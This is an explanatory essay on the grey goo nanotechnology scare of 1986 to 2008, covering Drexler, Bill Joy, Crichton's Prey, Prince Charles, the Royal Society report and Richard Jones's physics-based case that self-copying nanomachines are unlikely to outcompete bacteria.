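# Richard Jones on grey goo, Bill Joy and the nanotechnology catastrophe fears of the 2000s

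## How grey goo became a public fear, 1986 to 2004

Richard Jones is a British physicist who studies polymers, the long chain molecules that make up plastics, proteins and DNA. In 2004 he published *Soft Machines*, a book on nanotechnology for general readers, and that August he started a blog of the same name. Physics World's *Blog life* noted that he worked at Sheffield University and advised one of Britain's public research funders on nanotechnology. Living cells already run on tiny machines made of soft, flexible polymers, so a polymer physicist had reason to join an argument about what such machines can do.

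Grey goo is a scenario in which self-copying machines too small to see multiply out of control and consume the living world. Jones thought this very unlikely and the engineering behind it badly conceived, which is a weaker claim than saying that a law of physics forbids it. The scenario began as a few paragraphs in an optimistic book published in 1986. By 2003 it was on the front pages of British tabloids and had become mixed up with several other worries.

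### Drexler's replicators

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres across. The word covers a good deal of ordinary chemistry and chip-making, but in *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer K. Eric Drexler used it for a "molecular" technology that would place atoms individually. Everything from flint axes to silicon chips, he wrote, comes from "bulk" technology, which handles atoms in huge numbers. As evidence that molecular technology could work, he pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It follows instructions on a strand of RNA much as an old machine tool follows a punched tape. Drexler expected engineers to start with protein machines of this sort and use them to build tiny robot arms.

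The book centres on the assembler, a factory smaller than a cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of it as a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, a reader that turns bumps on a polymer tape into arm movements, and conveyors that bring in fuel and building material. The arm moves atoms into place, singly or in small groups, and chemical reactions bond them there. If the tape describes the whole apparatus, including the tape, the machine can build another like itself, which makes it a replicator.

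Drexler estimated how fast a replicator could copy itself. He put its parts at under 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. He also assumed it could assemble a million atoms per second, since fast enzymes already process almost a million molecules per second and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one should swing about fifty million times as quickly. At that rate, each copy would take 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium needs to replicate in good conditions.

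Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. Because the copies also make copies, the population doubles each round, whereas one machine working alone would make only 36 copies. After 36 rounds there would be 2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736 machines, which is Drexler's "over 68 billion".

If the atoms are mostly carbon, a replicator's billion atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the whole population of 68 billion weighs only a little over a milligram. But after 66 rounds of doubling, which take a bit more than 18 hours, the replicators would weigh over a ton. Drexler continued the calculation and found that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

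He did not expect this to happen in his example, because the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before. He also wrote that assemblers need materials, energy, instructions, and the machinery to use them in order to copy themselves. The calculation therefore shows how fast they could copy themselves while supplies last, but not whether they could find their own supplies in a field or a pond.

For the danger outdoors Drexler had a separate argument, and it was about competition. Artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of the 1980s might crowd out real ones. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He added a condition, "at least if we make no preparation", and proposed a defence, a sort of immune system for the biosphere made of protective nanomachines. The odd name had a point as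 well. Runaway replicators need be neither grey nor gooey, he explained, but machines able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass. (By June 2004 Drexler was arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines at all, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a notice on the news site Phys.org, reported.)

### Joy's argument for giving up research

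For fourteen years the idea stayed mostly among enthusiasts. In *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, the science writer Philip Ball (2003) wrote that it entered public consciousness in 2000, when *Wired* magazine published a long essay by Bill Joy in its April issue. Joy was hard to dismiss as a crank or an opponent of technology. He was a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and the software he had written as a graduate student grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

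Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, started from the point that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can, or one day could, copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. A country that wanted nuclear weapons needed scarce raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale facilities. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, and knowledge is easy to copy. Small groups or even individuals could then do the kind of harm that only states had been able to do, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The danger was greater because companies were developing all three technologies openly and for profit, whereas governments had kept the bomb in their own laboratories.

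Grey goo occupies only a few paragraphs of Joy's essay. His unease had begun with robots, after a conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about people merging with machines. Joy expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that an intelligent robot might follow, and saw only "a small step" from there to a robot species. He also feared an engineered plague, released by accident, by an army or by a terrorist. With nanotechnology, he feared both weapons that could target one region or one genetic group and the accident that Drexler had described, which Joy said could start in a single laboratory.

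It was also where Joy had the least evidence. By his own account, physicists had persuaded him around 1990 that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist friend told him that molecular electronics, circuits with single molecules as components, had become practical. From this he concluded that assemblers were "quite likely within the next 20 years". He reasoned that molecular electronics would make fortunes, which would pay for more nanotechnology of every kind. He did not explain how a molecular switch would lead to a machine that builds copies of itself.

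Joy rejected Drexler's defence too. He argued that nothing could stop a protective shield of nanomachines from developing something like an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere. He saw what he called relinquishment as the remaining option, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He cited as precedents the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would take inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

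The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at Davos in January 2001 and described the exchange two years later in the New York Review of Books. Dyson accepted that the dangers were real but objected to Joy's remedy, which he regarded as censorship of scientific inquiry. He preferred the example of the biologists who, in the 1970s, stopped all gene-splicing experiments for ten months, wrote rules for the risky ones, banned the most dangerous, and then resumed work. Joy's example, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, was a weaker precedent than it seemed, because the Soviet Union signed it and then violated it on a large scale for two decades. Dyson still thought the world was better off with the treaty.

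John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had recently written a book on the social side of information technology, objected to the method behind Joy's forecast. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they argued that Joy had tunnel vision because he considered a technology in isolation, projected its progress, and inferred what would happen to everyone. Forecasts made that way have a poor record. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech promised cars that would run on reactors the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Costs, protests, regulators and rival fuel producers had all held nuclear power back. Brown and Duguid's more recent example was genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought the spread of these crops was unstoppable, but within a few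 years boycotts, lawsuits and nervous farmers had stopped a good part of it.

Their complaint about nanotechnology was different, because there was hardly any technology yet for society to shape. They granted that computer simulations by Drexler's ally Ralph Merkle had shown nanoscale devices to be feasible in theory. But nobody had laid out a detailed route from the simulations to a working system, and Joy wrote as though the missing steps would happen more or less on their own.

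The two sides disagreed most sharply about replication. Joy treated it as a property of the machine, while Brown and Duguid argued that it depends at least as much on the environment. Their example was an invasive seaweed, then spreading along the coasts of France and California because it had found a favourable niche with no predators. They expected artificial replicators to be far more delicate, and quoted Merkle, no sceptic, as saying that such systems work in "carefully controlled artificial environments". They concluded that people could limit replication by controlling the environment, as they have limited disease with hand-washing and sanitary codes.

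This is a good answer to the fear of a laboratory accident, because a machine that needs a special broth would not spread far if it escaped down the drain. It works less well against someone who deliberately designs a machine to live on common materials, and Brown and Duguid did not claim to have ruled out malice. They thought that the steps from serious damage to the end of society were much harder than Joy supposed, and that new institutions could deal with the damage. Their scepticism was not always reliable, since they also judged that fluent conversation lay "well beyond machines", which now looks wrong.

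### What the machines do in *Prey*

In November 2002 Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey*, a thriller about nanotechnology. It spent four weeks at number one on the New York Times bestseller list. In the novel, a struggling Silicon Valley company tries to sell the American army a spy camera made of a cloud of flying micro-robots. A cloud escapes into the Nevada desert, where it hunts animals, learns from experience and becomes deadlier each hour. Other robots infect the people who made them and gradually take over their minds.

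In *Don't let Crichton's Prey scare you*, Chris Phoenix (2003) examined how the novel's swarm is supposed to form. Bacteria make chemicals, which the company turns into assemblers. The assemblers sit on other bacteria and use their products to build robots, each with a solar cell and an onboard computer. The robots do not copy themselves, but they evolve because the successful ones pass their programs to the next generation. Phoenix noted that Crichton never explains how a program gets from a robot back to the assemblers. The electronics also need gallium and arsenic, which are not common in a desert or a human body.

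The threat in *Prey* differs a good deal from Drexler's. Grey goo is mindless and destroys life by consuming organisms, or what they need, and turning it all into more goo. Crichton's swarm is a predator, frightening because it learns, and it depends on a production line of living bacteria. Hardly anyone distinguished the two. Ball, who thought grey goo was a fantasy, told his audience that Crichton had taken his villains from Drexler and that they could reduce anything to "a featureless sludge". In autumn 2004, the University of Toronto Magazine still described the novel as based on Drexler's idea.

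Crichton himself treated the danger as a serious possibility. He opened the book with an essay, "Artificial Evolution in the Twenty-first Century", about the prospect that someone will create evolving artificial organisms before governments can regulate them. If that happens, he wrote, "it is difficult to anticipate what the consequences might be", and he said this was the subject of the novel. Dyson took the warning seriously but found the novel's machines implausible. He estimated that a flyer the size of a blood cell could move through air at perhaps a tenth of an inch per second. But he agreed with Crichton that biological knowledge would become as dangerous as nuclear knowledge had been.

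Phoenix was less forgiving, though he was not an opponent of Drexler. He had taken Drexler's class at Stanford and co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He thought grey goo was a real possibility but extremely hard to design, probably harder than the Space Shuttle, and that a failing company could not create it by accident in a few weeks. He worried that the novel would do to nanotechnology what a geneticist friend said *Jurassic Park* had done to genetic engineering.

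### Prince Charles and the two academies

By February 2003, according to Ball, campaigners were calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology, and the British government's science minister had admitted that grey goo was central to his worries about the field. All of this came before the better-known episode in which the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, supposedly warned the nation about grey goo.

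Charles's known actions that spring were fairly modest. Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003), published on 2 May, mentions reports that he had asked to meet scientists from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, about the "enormous environmental and social risks" of nanotechnology. According to the article, he was concerned that the field was getting a lot of public money under possibly inadequate regulation. The article mentions grey goo only when scientists dismiss it. Mervyn Miles, a professor on the editorial board of the journal *Nanotechnology*, called it "just science fiction" and pointed out that bacteria already scavenge everywhere without having turned the world to goo. (This answer passes over Drexler's worry, which was about machines that would outcompete bacteria.) Ian Gibson, who chaired the House of Commons science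 committee, warned that someone as prominent as Charles should be careful not to lend weight to scare stories.

ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* confirms that Charles ordered several copies of *The Big Down*, a study by that organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of new technologies. News reports named the study as one source of his concern, though ETC Group had not spoken to him and could only call it reasonable to assume that he knew what was in it. Four of its 80 pages discuss molecular manufacturing, the part that could lead to grey goo, and the tabloids focused on those. Other pages cover the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, job losses, the consequences for national economies, and the danger that a few companies would own the technology. ETC Group had an interest in defending both the prince and its own work, but the page count is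 easy to check, and it fits what Times Higher Education reported of his concerns.

Charles gave his own version in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004. In *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, he recalled that his "first gentle attempt" to raise the subject had produced headlines such as "Prince fears grey goo nightmare". He wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe that self-copying robots would one day devour the planet, an idea he said belonged in science fiction. He was writing more than a year after the event and had more reason than anyone to make this denial, but nothing in the 2003 *Times Higher Education* report contradicts it.

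In the rest of the article, Charles doubted that the study of nanotechnology's risks could keep up with commerce, because only an estimated 5 per cent of the European Union's research funding for nanotechnology went on its environmental, social and ethical side. He asked whether patents on techniques so close to the self-assembly of living things might amount to patents on nature. He also asked who would lose when new products displaced old ones, whether the gap between rich and poor nations would widen, and who would be liable if things went wrong. Charles wanted a precautionary approach, and he quoted John Carroll, a retired Cambridge engineer, who brought up the thalidomide disaster and expected similar upsets from nanotechnology unless its developers took care.

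He was writing a few weeks before many of these questions received an official answer. In June 2003 the government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study, which they published at the end of July 2004 as *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. An opinion survey they commissioned for the study suggests that the fear had not gone very deep. Only 29 per cent of respondents had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 per cent could offer any definition. Of those who could, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent expected it to make life worse. However, the survey was about nanotechnology in general, not grey goo.

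The academies wrote little about grey goo itself. They had found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical nanomachines able to copy themselves "in the foreseeable future", and they noted that none of the industrial representatives they spoke to had raised the matter. They were judging what anyone was likely to build, and did not say that such machines were impossible.

They had much more to say about nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreens and other cosmetics. They concluded that most nanotechnologies pose no new risk to health, and that nearly all the concern is about manufactured particles and tubes that are loose rather than fixed in a material. Reactions happen at surfaces, and very small particles have much more surface for their weight than large ones, so at least some nanoparticles are likely to be more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles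 of the same chemical. They probably also get into cells more easily. Carbon nanotubes, thin rolls of carbon, might behave like asbestos fibres in the lungs, although early studies suggested that single tubes do not easily become airborne. There was virtually no information about effects on other species, or on soil and water.

The academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until researchers had studied their risks, and proposed a centre for this research, costing £5 million to £6 million per year for ten years. They also wanted cosmetics companies to publish their safety data. Press reports continued to contain errors. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* said the academies wanted to prohibit the production of free nanoparticles until more was known, but they had proposed banning the release of free nanoparticles in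 environmental uses, such as cleaning up polluted groundwater.

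## Jones's argument from the physics of small things, 2004 to 2008

Jones went further than the academies and tried to explain why self-copying nanomachines would be so hard to build, and why bacteria would probably outcompete them if anyone succeeded. He made this argument at length in *Soft Machines*, and in a few pages in *The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 Physics World article published just after the academies' report.

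The article divides nanotechnology into three kinds. What Jones called incremental nanotechnology improves ordinary materials by controlling their fine structure, and had already produced stain-resistant trousers and better sun creams. Evolutionary nanotechnology makes tiny working devices such as sensors and lasers. Radical nanotechnology is Drexler's original goal of sophisticated machines that work with atomic precision, and only this kind could lead to grey goo. Jones thought radical nanotechnology was possible but disagreed with Drexler about how to achieve it.

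Drexler wanted to build with hard materials such as diamond, using cogs, gears and bearings like those in a car. His best argument came from biology. Cells already contain excellent nanoscale machines, even though these are made of soft, floppy molecules and arose through the accidents of evolution. Drexler reasoned that an engineer using diamond and deliberate design should do much better. Jones agreed about the cells, but he thought Drexler had misread why their machines work so well. In Jones's view, their softness is an advantage in the conditions inside a cell, although it looks like a handicap to a mechanical engineer.

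### Why a shrunken submarine would not work

Newspapers often illustrated nanotechnology with a picture of a tiny submarine travelling through the bloodstream. Jones used the picture as an example of the general mistake of assuming that a machine that works at our scale will still work when shrunk. He gave three reasons why it would not: low Reynolds numbers, Brownian motion and strong surface forces. He didn't work out figures for these effects in his article, but doing so is easy.

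The Reynolds number compares an object's inertia, its tendency to keep moving, with the drag from the viscosity of the fluid around it. It equals the fluid's density times the object's speed and length, divided by the viscosity. For a 100-metre submarine moving through water at 10 metres per second, it is about 10⁹, so inertia dominates and the submarine coasts a long way after its engines stop. For an object 100 nanometres long, moving at 10 micrometres per second, it is about 10⁻⁶, so viscosity dominates. As Jones later put it, water in the domain of the cell behaves like thick molasses. If the object's engine stops, it coasts for less than a billionth of a second and travels less than a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom.

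Brownian motion is the constant jostling of a small object by the molecules around it. It barely affects a large submarine, because the molecular impacts on opposite sides cancel out almost perfectly, but they do not cancel out as well on a sphere 100 nanometres across. In a time *t*, the sphere typically wanders a distance of √(6*Dt*), where *D* measures how fast it diffuses. In water at room temperature, *D* is about 4 × 10⁻¹² square metres per second, so the sphere wanders about 5 micrometres in a second, or fifty times its own width.

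The craft can swim 10 micrometres in a second, but the collisions also turn it. It loses its heading in less than a thousandth of a second, after swimming only about 4 nanometres. Unless something keeps it pointing the right way, its engine makes almost no difference to where it ends up.

Surface forces are the weak attractions between any two things that come very close together, and they matter more as objects shrink because small objects have more surface relative to their volume. Jones expected the nanosubmarine to stick to the first surface it met. A rough calculation supports him. The attraction between a 100-nanometre sphere and a flat wall it touches under water is around 10⁻⁹ newtons, whereas pushing the sphere through water at 10 micrometres per second takes about 10⁻¹⁴ newtons. An engine designed to swim at that speed would be around 100,000 times too weak to pull the craft free.

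Drexler was unhappy with the choice of picture and said that he was not responsible for "ridiculous artists concepts". Jones replied in a 2004 post on his blog, Soft Machines (on the same page as *If biology is so smart*), that the same image was on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to promote his kind of nanotechnology. Jones's point about publicity was fair, but so was Drexler's about engineering, because the machinery in his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), would run inside a sealed casing, in a vacuum, with no water to slow it down and no protein to clog it. Jones's objections to the submarine were therefore not enough to criticise that design.

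### Gears that will not keep still

Even in a vacuum, with no water or anything else hitting it, a very small solid part at room temperature constantly flexes and changes size because heat makes its atoms vibrate. Mechanical engineering depends on parts that fit closely, and Jones doubted that parts moving like this would fit well enough.

A machinist might make a gear accurate to one part in ten thousand. For a gear 10 nanometres across, the same accuracy would be a thousandth of a nanometre, or roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom. Atoms of the same kind are identical, so the gear might well come out exactly the right size, but keeping it in place would be harder. To limit its thermal wobble to a thousandth of a nanometre at room temperature, the mounting would have to be about nine times as stiff as a single bond between two carbon atoms. This may be possible, because diamond has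 many such bonds working together, and a given design might tolerate more wobble. But the mounting has to be attached to something, which will also wobble. Jones noticed that the computer simulations of such machines fixed some parts of the structure in space, which removed this difficulty.

He collected his technical doubts in December 2005 in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a blog post that asks for specific research on each:

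1. Machine parts may not keep their shape. Surfaces tend to rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coating of carbon that resembles graphite.
2. Thermal noise may ruin close tolerances. Drexler had calculated that the tip of a molecular arm could hold its position to within an atom's width, but Jones wanted simulations of whole machines on wobbling supports.
3. Moving parts leak energy into vibrations, which is to say heat. Where Jones could compare Drexler's friction estimates with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low.
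4. The machines need a motor. Drexler had outlined an ingenious electrostatic one, but nobody had specified its materials or tested the design atom by atom.
5. The sealed casing needs openings. Raw materials have to get in and products have to get out, while water and oxygen stay out almost perfectly.
6. Nobody had a convincing route from existing technology to the finished machines.

In his fifth challenge, Jones disputed the defence that the machinery would be safe in its casing. A computer chip can be completely sealed because only electrical signals go in and out, but a machine that builds things or repairs cells has to exchange molecules with its surroundings. Drexler's supporters pointed out that cell membranes have pumps that select particular molecules. Jones thought this example supported his own argument, because the pumps work by being flexible and they make mistakes. A calcium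 pump works well enough if it usually rejects sodium, but a few stray oxygen molecules could do permanent chemical damage to the machinery in the vacuum.

For the sixth challenge, he considered two proposals. Robert Freitas, who co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, wanted to improve the scanning probe microscopes that already push single atoms around on surfaces. Drexler preferred to start with soft machines that work in water, as cells do, and move on to diamond later. Jones liked the beginning of Drexler's plan, which was close to his own, but could not see how anyone would get from a wet, flexible technology to a dry, rigid one.

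Jones meant the list to be useful. In the comments, he compared it to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal but award $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years. He wrote, however, that a 15-year timeline was "simply not credible", whether or not the technology eventually proved feasible.

### What Jones did not claim

None of these six challenges depends on Drexler's machines breaking a law of nature. In the Physics World article, Jones wrote that he did not think Drexler's approach "fundamentally contradicts any physical laws". But he thought its supporters underestimated the problems that Brownian motion and surface forces would cause, and that it was the least likely of all the routes to radical nanotechnology to deliver results.

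Editors did not always keep to this distinction. In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity, the predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours and improves itself ever faster. It included an article by Jones (2008), *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture*, and the editors wrote on the contents page that tiny body-repairing robots "violate the laws of physics". In *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, the Foresight Institute correctly objected that Jones had never said this, and quoted a sentence from page 215 of *Soft Machines* that is almost the same as the one in Physics World. In the article, Jones wrote that "we have no idea" whether complex, rigid machines can survive in the nanoworld, and that they would probably work in a narrow range of environments if they worked at all. He thought that if they needed a vacuum and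 very low temperatures, they would have practically no economic importance. Machines with those requirements would also be poorly suited to consuming the natural environment, as grey goo is supposed to do.

Jones was just as careful about arguments on his own side. Drexler's most famous critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. Smalley argued that a molecular robot's hands would be too big and too sticky to handle single atoms. His names for these problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers", had become shorthand for the scientific case against Drexler. In another 2004 post on the Soft Machines blog, Jones concluded that Smalley had not decisively refuted Drexler.

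Smalley argued that no robot arm, or set of arms, could steer atoms along the right path in a chemical reaction. Each atom can go in several directions, so the possible paths from the starting materials to the product are too many to imagine. Jones replied that this would rule out ordinary chemistry too. A chemist who heats a flask doesn't steer the atoms, yet the reaction usually works. It works because the possible arrangements of the atoms form a landscape of high and low energy, and in many reactions this landscape is simple, with one valley for the starting materials, another for the product, and a pass between them. The atoms go over the pass because every other route is much too steep. Holding one of the molecules on a surface leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong, so it should make the reaction easier.

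Jones also discussed an experiment in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to prepare two molecules of iodobenzene, push them together and join them into one molecule of biphenyl. He suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled this out. But he added that the experiment took place at 20 degrees above absolute zero, presumably so that the molecules would stay put, and that the experimenters had to use the tip to add and remove electrons as well as to push the molecules together. The result supports Drexler's claim that such chemistry is possible, but also Jones's view that it would be hard to do in a warm, wet place.

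When Freitas and Merkle answered the Spectrum article, Jones restated his position in a 2009 blog post, on the same page as Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*. He wrote that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility", but that an outcome the laws of physics allow is not necessarily likely, "let alone inevitable".

### Why grey goo would have to beat bacteria

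This argument gives a reason to doubt rigid replicators but does not cover soft ones, which can exist, since bacteria are soft replicators. Jones accepted Drexler's point that sophisticated molecular-scale machines are possible because cells are full of them, calling it "undoubtedly correct" in *Debating nanotechnologies*, a 2005 post on the Soft Machines blog. He saw no reason in principle why people could not build their own on the same design principles.

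He therefore needed a separate argument about grey goo, and it does not depend on what the goo is made of. It goes roughly like this:

1. To consume the living world, grey goo would have to outcompete the organisms that already live in it.
2. Evolution has had billions of years to adapt those organisms to the physics of the nanoscale.
3. To make grey goo, people would therefore have to out-engineer evolution, by designing a synthetic form of life better adapted to the Earth than life itself.
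4. Nobody will be able to do this for decades, and perhaps nobody ever will.

The step about competition comes almost directly from Drexler's own warning about artificial plants and bacteria. Jones thought that scientists who simply laughed at grey goo were missing its implication that engineers can produce something fitter, in Darwin's sense, than existing organisms. His argument is also broader than Brown and Duguid's answer to Joy, which worked best against laboratory accidents. On Jones's account, a machine has to compete with bacteria for food whether its designer was malicious or careless.

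Most of his evidence is about how well adapted life is. His favourite example is ATP synthase, a rotary protein motor that organisms as different as bacteria and elephants use to make ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. The motor sits in a membrane, and hydrogen ions flowing through the motor turn its rotor. The turning shaft changes the shape of the surrounding protein, which pushes the ingredients of ATP together. Jones put the motor's efficiency at very close to 100 per cent, and noted that steam turbines and petrol engines rarely exceed 50 per cent.

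The comparison is a little unfair to the engineers. Thermodynamics limits how much heat turbines and petrol engines can turn into work, but ATP synthase does not run on heat. Neither does a large electric motor, which can be more than 90 per cent efficient. Jones's main point still holds. If a natural motor wastes almost nothing, a synthetic one cannot be much more efficient, however strong its materials are.

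He also argued that the motor is so good because cells use Brownian motion and sticky surfaces, which a diamond machine would have to fight. Random jostling carries molecules to where they are needed, so the cell can manage without pipes for most purposes. Surface forces pull the right molecules together into larger structures, a process called self-assembly. A soft molecule can also do work by changing shape, without a piston.

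Jones argued that biology's solutions get better the closer they are to the nanoscale, though he said it would be absurd to think that everything in biology is close to perfect. He made the argument on the Soft Machines blog in reply to Chris Phoenix, who had criticised *Prey*. Phoenix had asked why life had never discovered graphite, given that it is so strong and that chemists had made sheets of more than 200 carbon atoms in solution. Jones reasoned that molecular machines were the first problem evolution had to solve, so it has had the longest time to work on them and was least constrained by what had already evolved. Later inventions, such as the eye, had to use parts that had evolved for something else.

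Graphite is strong, but a small organism usually needs to be tough and able to heal more than it needs to be strong. Strength also depends on avoiding defects, and a long chain molecule is much easier to make without defects than a sheet. This explanation is reasonable, but Jones supplied it after the fact, and nobody can rerun evolution to check it.

The last step of Jones's argument, about what people can do, is partly a forecast. In Physics World he wrote that out-engineering evolution was "unrealistic in the next 20 years" and probably for much longer. Biologists had a parts list for the cell but understood very little about how the parts work together. He did not claim to know whether people could ever out-engineer evolution. The answer depends on how many times life began, how many other chemical schemes arose and failed, and whether any of them lost by bad luck when they might have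 done better. Evolution is very good at finding solutions, but it may not always find the best one. Still, he would be "very surprised" if people could do better.

Jones therefore considered grey goo unlikely but did not rule it out. In *How much should we worry about bionanotechnology?*, another post on his blog, he accepted that people might one day build an artificial system that meets some general definition of life, and said that society should discuss the implications well in advance. This is compatible with his argument about grey goo, since something can be alive without competing well with bacteria.

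By 2008 Jones gave grey goo only a few lines. His Spectrum article explains why anyone had wanted replicators. A human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms, and a pancreas has at least 80 billion cells. Even at the million atoms per second that Drexler had hoped for, a single arm would need around 250 billion years to build a pancreas. Replicators would shorten this by first building more replicators. But Drexler and his colleagues had since replaced them with a nanofactory, in which countless tiny production lines repeat simple operations. Jones compared this to Henry Ford's mass production.

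### Jones on Crichton, Joy and Charles

Jones wrote very little about the people who had made grey goo famous. The Physics World article mentions *Prey* once, as a novel that grey goo inspired, and does not review its science. His argument applies at least in part to Crichton's swarm, because air would act like a thick fluid on robots that small. But the swarm relies on living bacteria, so it does not have to outcompete them.

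In a later book chapter, *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), Jones credited Joy's "influential article" with making the idea of grey goo widely known, and Charles's "high-profile public intervention" with starting the British debate about nanotechnology. He was describing the two men's influence, not judging their arguments. Jones found it curious that many of the people who talked most about the worst dangers of radical nanotechnology were also its greatest enthusiasts. He cited the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who thought that debating the ethics of a speculative technology makes it seem more credible.

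Jones made his case against giving up research in reply to the environmental writer Bill McKibben rather than Joy. In *Enough*, McKibben had argued that humanity should stop developing nanotechnology and genetic engineering before it lost something essential. Jones shared his dislike of transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing, death and other human limits through technology, but thought that existing technology was not good enough to stop at. He cited the scientist Vaclav Smil's calculation that farming without artificial fertiliser could feed only 40 per cent of the world's population at current average diets. The world cannot do without the fertiliser, but making it uses a great deal of fossil fuel, so the world cannot carry on as it is either. This is an argument against a general halt to research, but a weaker one against Joy, who wanted to give up only the most dangerous technologies.

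Jones's argument about replicators does not answer the questions that Charles actually asked, though Jones took some of the same worries seriously. He thought it prudent to handle carbon nanotubes with care, but he opposed a blanket ban on nanoparticles, partly because milk is full of them. He also found it odd that the debate in 2005 had come to focus so heavily on whether nanoparticles are toxic, and suspected that the subject suited campaigners, companies, governments, and scientists in need of grants alike. He wanted more discussion of privacy, because evolutionary nanotechnology would make computers cheap enough to put in every object, where they could be used to watch people.

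## Replies to Jones's argument, and how well it holds

Jones argues against grey goo on the grounds that life is close to the best that anyone can do at the nanoscale, and that a replicator would have to be better engineered than life to overrun it. Drexler's allies rarely addressed either claim. They were more interested in how fast a replicator could spread if someone built one, and in whether anyone would want to build one.

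### Freitas's estimate of speed and heat

Freitas (2000) tried to quantify grey goo in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, four years before *Soft Machines* came out. "Ecophagy" is his word for eating the environment. He assumed the replicator could exist. His machine has 70 million atoms, weighs about as much as the smallest cell that can live independently, and can digest any living thing for carbon and fuel. He gave it 100 seconds to copy itself, a tenth of Drexler's figure. He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, about 23 per cent of it carbon. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one machine would turn all that carbon into replicators in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

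Several things would slow the self-copying machines down. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the world from one starting point, or less if someone released them in many places. The designs in Drexler's *Nanosystems* also contain far more sulphur than living things do, and Freitas calculated that waiting for enough of it might make copying up to 41 times slower.

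Freitas thought heat was a tighter limit. Rearranging chemical bonds gives off waste heat, and he used Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product. Replicators that worked too fast would overheat the material they feed on. If they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the level that climatologists would notice immediately, they would need about 20 months to finish consuming the biosphere. Faster replicators would produce more warming, so people would notice them sooner.

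Freitas's estimate of 20 months looks too long on his own figures. To get it, he in effect multiplied 100 megajoules per kilogram by the mass of the biosphere, which gives 5 × 10²³ joules. But he also calculated that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. The replicators could collect more energy from sunlight, but that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. To keep the Earth 4°C warmer, they would have to give off about 10¹⁶ watts. At that rate, 10²³ joules would last 10⁷ seconds, or roughly four months.

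Another of Freitas's scenarios leaves much less time to respond. Replicators floating in the air could live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and starve plants of light. He estimated that they would go from dimming the Sun by 1 per cent to blotting it out in only three and a half hours. He hoped that better dust monitors would detect them long before that, and that defensive machines would then remove them from the air. The defenders would therefore need nanotechnology about as advanced as the replicators.

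Freitas recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites, research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators out of non-biological parts. He did not expect an accident, because a machine able to eat the biosphere would take a long and deliberate effort to design.

These calculations do not rebut Jones's argument, because Freitas started with a machine that Jones doubted anyone would build. Freitas supported Jones on one point, since he thought early nanomachines would probably use energy no more efficiently than natural enzymes, which "have been evolving for efficiency over eons".

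### From accident to deliberate use

In June 2004, shortly before Jones's article in Physics World, Phoenix and Drexler published the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They accepted that runaway replicators are physically possible, but argued that manufacturers would do better with simple robot arms fixed inside a factory and supplied with purified raw materials. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket", according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*.

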